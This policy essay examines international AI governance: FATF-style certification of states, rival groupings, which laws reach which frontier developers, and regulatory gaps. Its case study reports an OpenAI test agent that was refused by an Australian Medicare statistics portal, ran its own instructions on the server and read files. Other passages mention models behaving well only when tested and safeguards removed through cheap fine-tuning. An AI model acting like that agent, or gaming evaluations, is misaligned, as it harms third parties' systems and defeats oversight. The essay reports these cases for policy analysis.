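The rating also goes out of date quickly. If the developer releases a model every three months, it will release about nine while Marenia is on the list, and the lack of new chips will not make any of them safer. After the delisting, the regulator's best engineers might leave for higher salaries at the developer, and other states might not notice until the next evaluation.

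### Altman's forum

Sam Altman's 2026 proposal for an international forum led by the United States also connects standards to trade. Countries would get access to technology if they followed the forum's standards. Withholding access from a country that breaks the standards would have much the same effect as an export ban under Trager's scheme.

The difference is that a threat to withhold the technology would put pressure on partner countries but not on the United States, which already has it. The forum could assure Americans that a partner country protects the models it receives against theft. It would assure that country about OpenAI only if the standards also applied to American developers and someone other than the United States could judge whether they complied.

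Altman's company also sells the technology, so it would benefit commercially from a forum that brought more countries into the American market. That does not make the proposal bad, and the United States would probably be more willing to join a body it led than one that could put it on a list. But other governments would have good reason to ask for a share in the decisions. Trager and colleagues suggest a board with some seats reserved for the states with the most advanced AI industries and others for states without one.

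### Can a good regulator guarantee safe developers?

A state could pass an honest evaluation and still have an unsafe developer. Its regulator might correctly apply the standard tests to a model that recognises them and behaves well only during them. More inspectors or stricter laws would not solve this, because the weakness is in the tests.

A single verdict on a state also hides differences between its companies. If four American developers were careful and a fifth was reckless, a certificate would make all five look safe. If the body refused the certificate, the careful four would lose customers for something they could not control. Refusal might still do some good if the four had enough political influence, since they would have a reason to press for stricter regulation of the fifth, much as American nuclear operators pressed one another after Three Mile Island.

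Members could avoid this problem by setting conditions for companies as well. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises such a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. They want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to developers that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. A careful American company could then qualify even if its government refused to take part. Trager and colleagues include checks on foreign companies as an option, but warn that these checks would be controversial and could make a state's certificate worth less.

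### Who would punish a listed state?

Banks punish listed countries out of self-interest, because a bank that deals with the wrong customer can lose its access to dollars. A company that buys a cheap AI model from a listed state faces no such danger, and if someone later uses the model to attack a power grid, most of the damage falls on other people. Insurers could change this by refusing to cover companies that use such models, but otherwise governments would have to do most of the punishing themselves.

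Trager thinks they have the means, because the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, Germany the optical equipment, South Korea the memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials. Without these supplies, a country would struggle to build more computing power. But its existing chips would keep working, so withholding supplies would do little at first about a dangerous model that a developer had already trained.

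Each supplier would also lose sales. If the Dutch government stopped exports to a large customer, it would hurt one of the country's most valuable companies and might face retaliation. The stricter version of the 2023 proposal, which makes enforcement a condition of certification, therefore seems necessary for AI rather than just useful. In finance, FATF can rely on banks to do much of the enforcement out of fear.

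Even severe penalties don't make a state comply if it can withstand them. North Korea, for example, has been subject to FATF's countermeasures since 2011 and is still on the black list.

### Would the United States and China join?

Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. FATF's experience is some evidence for this, because both countries already belong to it and let foreigners evaluate them. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December. Certification would also spare China the inspections of model weights and training processes that it refuses to accept.

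But the United States would fail some of Trager's suggested standards today. Using the auditors in the White House Accord is voluntary, as is the federal review of models before release, so American law does not require developers to undergo the outside assessments that the standards might demand. The new body would have to list the United States, which has the most leading developers, give it time to change its laws, or drop the requirement. Dropping it would be the easiest way to get the United States to join, but would remove much of the assurance that other countries wanted.

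FATF's record suggests that a body certifying states might not penalize the most powerful ones. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on company ownership, but FATF never put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Although FATF has listed some large economies, including Russia in 2000 and Turkey in 2021, none of them had the power over dollar payments that makes the lists effective.

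The United States has similar power over AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the EU. The il Giornale opinion column *Il freno d’emergenza dell’Ia* says Trump rejected the idea of global rules at the Shenzhen summit in November, shortly before he spoke of joint guardrails with China.

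Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that neither government is likely to hold back unless it can confirm that the other is doing the same.

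Both arguments concern slowing down, but most of Trager's standards would let developers keep working. A duty to report incidents burdens the country in second place no more than it does the leader. But if regulators in both countries strictly enforced the rule on AI that develops its own successors, it could preserve the American lead. If they enforced it in name only, a country that obeyed it could fall behind. China and the United States could more easily begin with incident reports and outside assessments, and leave that rule until they had better ways to verify compliance.

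### Rival groupings

Governments are forming groups around AI, but neither of the two main ones certifies its members' regulation of AI developers. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and India followed in February 2026. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presented as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in AI's benefits. China offered Shanghai as its headquarters.

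Pax Silica could become an effective enforcer, because its members make many of the things that a listed state would need. But Japan and South Korea, two of the suppliers on Trager's list, might then have to put pressure on the United States, which leads the group. They could use the group's supply chain against China or a smaller state far more easily than against the United States. China would probably see a safety list from such a group as another export control, even if the evaluators had worked honestly.

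The Chinese-led organisation could attract countries that care more about access to AI than about testing it. If it also issued certificates, a state that failed one group's evaluation could turn to the other for chips, models and customers. FATF's lists work partly because banks in most countries need dollars and have no good substitute, but two separate AI supply chains would give states an alternative. Each group might then relax its standards to avoid losing members to the other.

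The two groups could still agree on a few common standards and send joint teams of evaluators from both to each state. If American and Chinese officials had read the same regulator's files, they would find it harder to give opposite accounts of them. Countries that belonged to both groups, or to neither, could host the first visits, since Washington and Beijing would have less to hide there.

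## Which rules reach which developers

Evaluators who wanted to certify a state would start with its laws, but each law covers only some frontier model developers. OpenAI has legal duties in Europe, California and South Korea, while DeepSeek is accountable mainly to the Chinese government. Some governments have no power over a developer even when its AI agent breaks into their computers, as Australia found in 2026.

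### Five ways to reach a company

A rule can reach a company only if something links the company to the state that made it. Five links matter for AI:

- **Establishment.** A state can regulate companies that have their headquarters or an office on its territory.
- **Sales.** It can set conditions for anyone who offers a product to its residents.
- **Output.** It can regulate a foreign system whose results people use at home. Suppose a Spanish insurer sends its claims to an Indian firm, which scores them with AI and returns the scores. The EU's AI Act covers the Indian firm's system, even though nobody sold it in Spain.
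- **Computing.** It can control the chips and data centres that a developer uses. Chinese developers had been renting restricted American chips in other countries' data centres, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this loophole, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **Signature.** A company can accept a rule that would not otherwise apply to it.

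A government has the most power over a company established in its territory, because officials can search the company's offices and freeze its bank accounts. It has less power over a company that only sells there, and that power lasts only as long as the company wants to keep those customers. Voluntary commitments can cover companies that no law covers, but only if those companies are willing to sign.

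### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, notes that this is true whether or not the provider charges for the model. A Chinese company that lets Europeans download its weights for free can therefore be a provider under the Act.

A foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documents for ten years and deals with the AI Office. This gives officials someone within reach of European courts. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 falls below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

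Developers come under the Code of Practice by signing it. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The Commission still listed xAI as having signed only one chapter. Meta had refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list either. UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has said it will check non-signatories more strictly.

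### American states and Washington

California's law on frontier AI has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

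New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires an outside audit. Illinois appears to be the first state to require independent audits, though developers do not have to arrange them yet.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws without passing a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. As introduced in July 2026, it would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, which are the main subjects of the state laws.

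In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, but the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and may not need his support. There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

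The US government can still act faster and further than any of these laws allow. Federal review of models before release is voluntary, but export controls are binding. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

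LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that American export controls had previously focused on chips and the tools for making them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order to limit foreign access an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide, according to The Free Press Journal.

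The order was binding and took effect within hours, but it gave outsiders almost no assurance. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, and it thought such a narrow weakness did not justify recalling the model. Two days earlier, Anthropic had itself called for a government power to block models with unacceptable risks. Foreign governments lost access and later regained it without seeing any evidence of whether the models were dangerous or safe.

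### China, South Korea, Japan and Britain

China's rules depend mainly on where the users are. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow interim measures. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must pass a security assessment before launch and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model but offers no service to the Chinese public, so they exclude most internal research and do not protect someone in Brazil who uses that company's model.

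The Cyberspace Administration of China has recently called for further measures, including monitoring of models' behaviour, safety testing and safeguards against loss of control. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, find that the government has plenty of power over its companies but splits oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best Chinese experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a model. The government has also sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Such a limit could protect people abroad more than the existing rules do, because it would apply before anyone could download the weights.

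South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Large foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a representative there, much as in the EU. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It also requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, but only for systems that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train and meet further criteria. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

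Japan's AI law, fully in force since September 2025, contains no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases and give advice. Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests many of them under agreements with developers, who can decline because the institute has no legal power to require testing. General laws on data protection and computer misuse still apply in both countries.

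### Eight developers

The table shows how some of these regimes apply to eight developers. "Duty" means at least some of the law's rules apply, and "promise" means a voluntary commitment. The last column covers the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), ten AI companies and six countries signed it. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no common limits on risk, the article reports.

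| Developer | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California | China | 2024 commitments | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Duty | Promise | Duty | Nothing | Promise (Seoul) | Promise | Promise |
| Anthropic | Duty | Promise | Duty | Nothing | Promise (Seoul) | Promise | Promise |
| Google | Duty | Promise | Duty | Nothing | Promise (Seoul) | Promise | Nothing |
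| Meta | Duty | Nothing | Duty | Nothing | Promise (Seoul) | Promise | Nothing |
| xAI | Duty | Promise (safety chapter) | Duty | Nothing | Promise (Seoul) | Promise | Nothing |
| Mistral | Duty | Promise | Probably nothing | Nothing | Promise (Seoul) | Nothing | Promise |
| DeepSeek | Duty | Nothing | Probably nothing | Duty | Promise (Chinese) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba | Duty | Nothing | Unclear | Duty | Promise (Chinese) | Nothing | Nothing |

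The California column is partly guesswork, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but outsiders cannot be sure it has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model.

The duty in the EU column is the same for every company but easier to enforce against some than others. Google has offices, staff and billions of euros of revenue in Europe, so the Commission can collect a fine. DeepSeek gives its weights away and could ignore a fine more easily.

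American developers have also promised more than Chinese ones, at least to foreigners. Even if China's government were strict with its developers, people abroad would have few published commitments to check those developers against.

### What slips through

Most of these laws apply to products, so they largely don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. California's summaries are an exception. In them, developers give one state office their own assessment of the risks from internal use, but the office has no authority to test the model, and the public does not see the summaries.

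Modified models are a second gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that the most dangerous changes use far less compute than any such threshold. It cites the British institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

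A rough calculation shows how far below. A model with 100 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the line is at 10²⁵. Suppose someone retrains it on 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them five times:

6 × 100 billion × 250,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about one 67-millionth of the amount needed to make the person a provider. A much lower threshold would not help, because it would also cover thousands of harmless changes, such as teaching a model a law firm's vocabulary. A rule would have to depend on how the change affects the model's behaviour, which officials can discover only by testing.

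Users can remove a model's safeguards even when its weights are secret. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But the owner of a closed model can inspect what customers upload and cancel their accounts.

Finally, a developer can leave a market. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere built on the models. The Commission's guidelines partly cover such exclusions. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. This keeps someone legally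 responsible, but the company may not know how the model was trained or be able to find out.

### An American agent in an Australian portal

In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run its own instructions on the server. It read program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

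Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal (18 June in California) |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, see the email |
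| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |

Australia therefore waited 83 days for the email. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovering the breach and notifying Australia "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

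OpenAI has more duties and promises in the table than almost any other developer, yet none of them clearly required it to tell Australia:

| Regime | Did OpenAI have to report this? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not; the incident caused none of the serious harms the Act lists | The AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California | Probably not; nobody was hurt | The state's emergency office | 15 days after discovery |
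| New York | No; the law was not in force | A state office | 72 hours |
| US federal law | No; Lee and Hedlin find no such rule for AI developers | Nobody | No deadline |
| White House Accord and Paris Call | No; OpenAI signed both after the event | Nobody specified | No deadline |
| Australian law | Apparently not | Nobody | No deadline |

Two entries are open to argument. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A breach of a statistics website may not be serious enough, and it is doubtful that the Code applies to an unreleased model being tested outside Europe. California's definition of a critical incident covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nothing published about the Medicare breach clearly meets that definition. Even if both rules had applied,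 the reports would have gone to regulators in Brussels and Sacramento, who would not have had to pass them on to the Australian government.

Australia already had rules on data breaches, but they put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data and apply when personal information is involved. Services Australia could not report a break-in it had not noticed, and when an AI agent breaks in, its developer may be the only one who knows.

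The criminal law was not much more useful. Australia prohibits hacking, but its offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but no court has decided that, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

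Parliament could still ask questions in public. Sam Altman declined to appear before its inquiry in October, but Kwon flew in from the United States and began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company would now notify victims immediately, even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that it had also begun to monitor its tests in real time, which let it tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Pressure changed OpenAI's practice, although the law had not. But OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, and a developer with no customers there could have ignored the invitation.

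On 10 November the Australian government announced a new AI safety regulator, with a bill due in 2027. It plans to make companies notify it quickly of incidents and allow independent checks of their models. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the duties under consideration would cover all stages of development as well as products on sale. They could therefore apply to internal tests. Officials are also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Prosecutors would have to show only that the precautions were inadequate, without proving intent.

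Australian ministers have described the plan in firmer terms than the review behind it used. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the review's recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The government has not published the full review.

A reporting deadline alone would have cut the delay by less than half. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of documenting the breach on 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, so a duty to monitor tests would have mattered more than a duty to report breaches. Australia also needs a better way to receive reports, since news of the breach took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

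The new law will also need a link to the developer. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the law will cover companies operating in Australia. That would include OpenAI, which has a team there, but perhaps not a foreign company whose only contact with Australia was the break-in. The government also hopes to persuade developers to train models in the country, which would in effect make computing another link. It thinks this would give it more "access and influence".

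### Does one strict market set practice everywhere?

Small countries might not need their own links to developers if companies applied the strictest market's rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence on rules for chemicals, privacy and other subjects. It happens only when the market is too valuable for a company to leave and making one version of its product is cheaper than making two.

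The second condition holds for some AI rules but not others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns €20 billion a year, €4 billion of it in the EU. If it spends €40 million evaluating a new model that customers everywhere use, the rest of the world benefits at no extra cost. But if a strict filter annoys customers and reduces revenue by 1% wherever it applies, it costs €200 million worldwide and only €40 million in the EU. Even if a separate European version costs €20 million to run, the developer saves €140 million by filtering only there.

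In 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month. In response, OpenAI gave users everywhere a way to turn off their chat history. But it offered only Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their personal data in training, and it added an age check only in Italy.

Companies have also delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, about four months after launching it in the United States and Britain, once it had answered questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. These cases show that companies will treat Europe separately, but they mainly concerned data protection. They don't show how companies will respond to safety rules that the Commission has been able to enforce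 only since August 2026.

There is slight evidence that the Code has influenced safety practices. In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety and security work fitted the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). That may mean the Code changed what OpenAI does, but the company had published its own safety framework in 2023, before the Code existed. Stronger evidence would be a burdensome precaution that OpenAI took worldwide only after the Code required it.

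Other governments have copied the EU selectively. South Korea adopted a broad AI law that requires a local representative, but its compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's and its fines are far lower. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 that resembled parts of the AI Act. In May 2026, after xAI and the US Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a version based on notices to consumers.

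The Brussels effect is therefore most plausible for work on the model itself, such as evaluations and protection against theft, and least plausible for limits on what customers can do. Even where it works, other countries get safer models without the evidence that they are safer. A developer that writes a model report for the AI Office does not have to send it to the Australian government. But sending a copy would take very little extra work, so Australia could make it a condition of doing business there.
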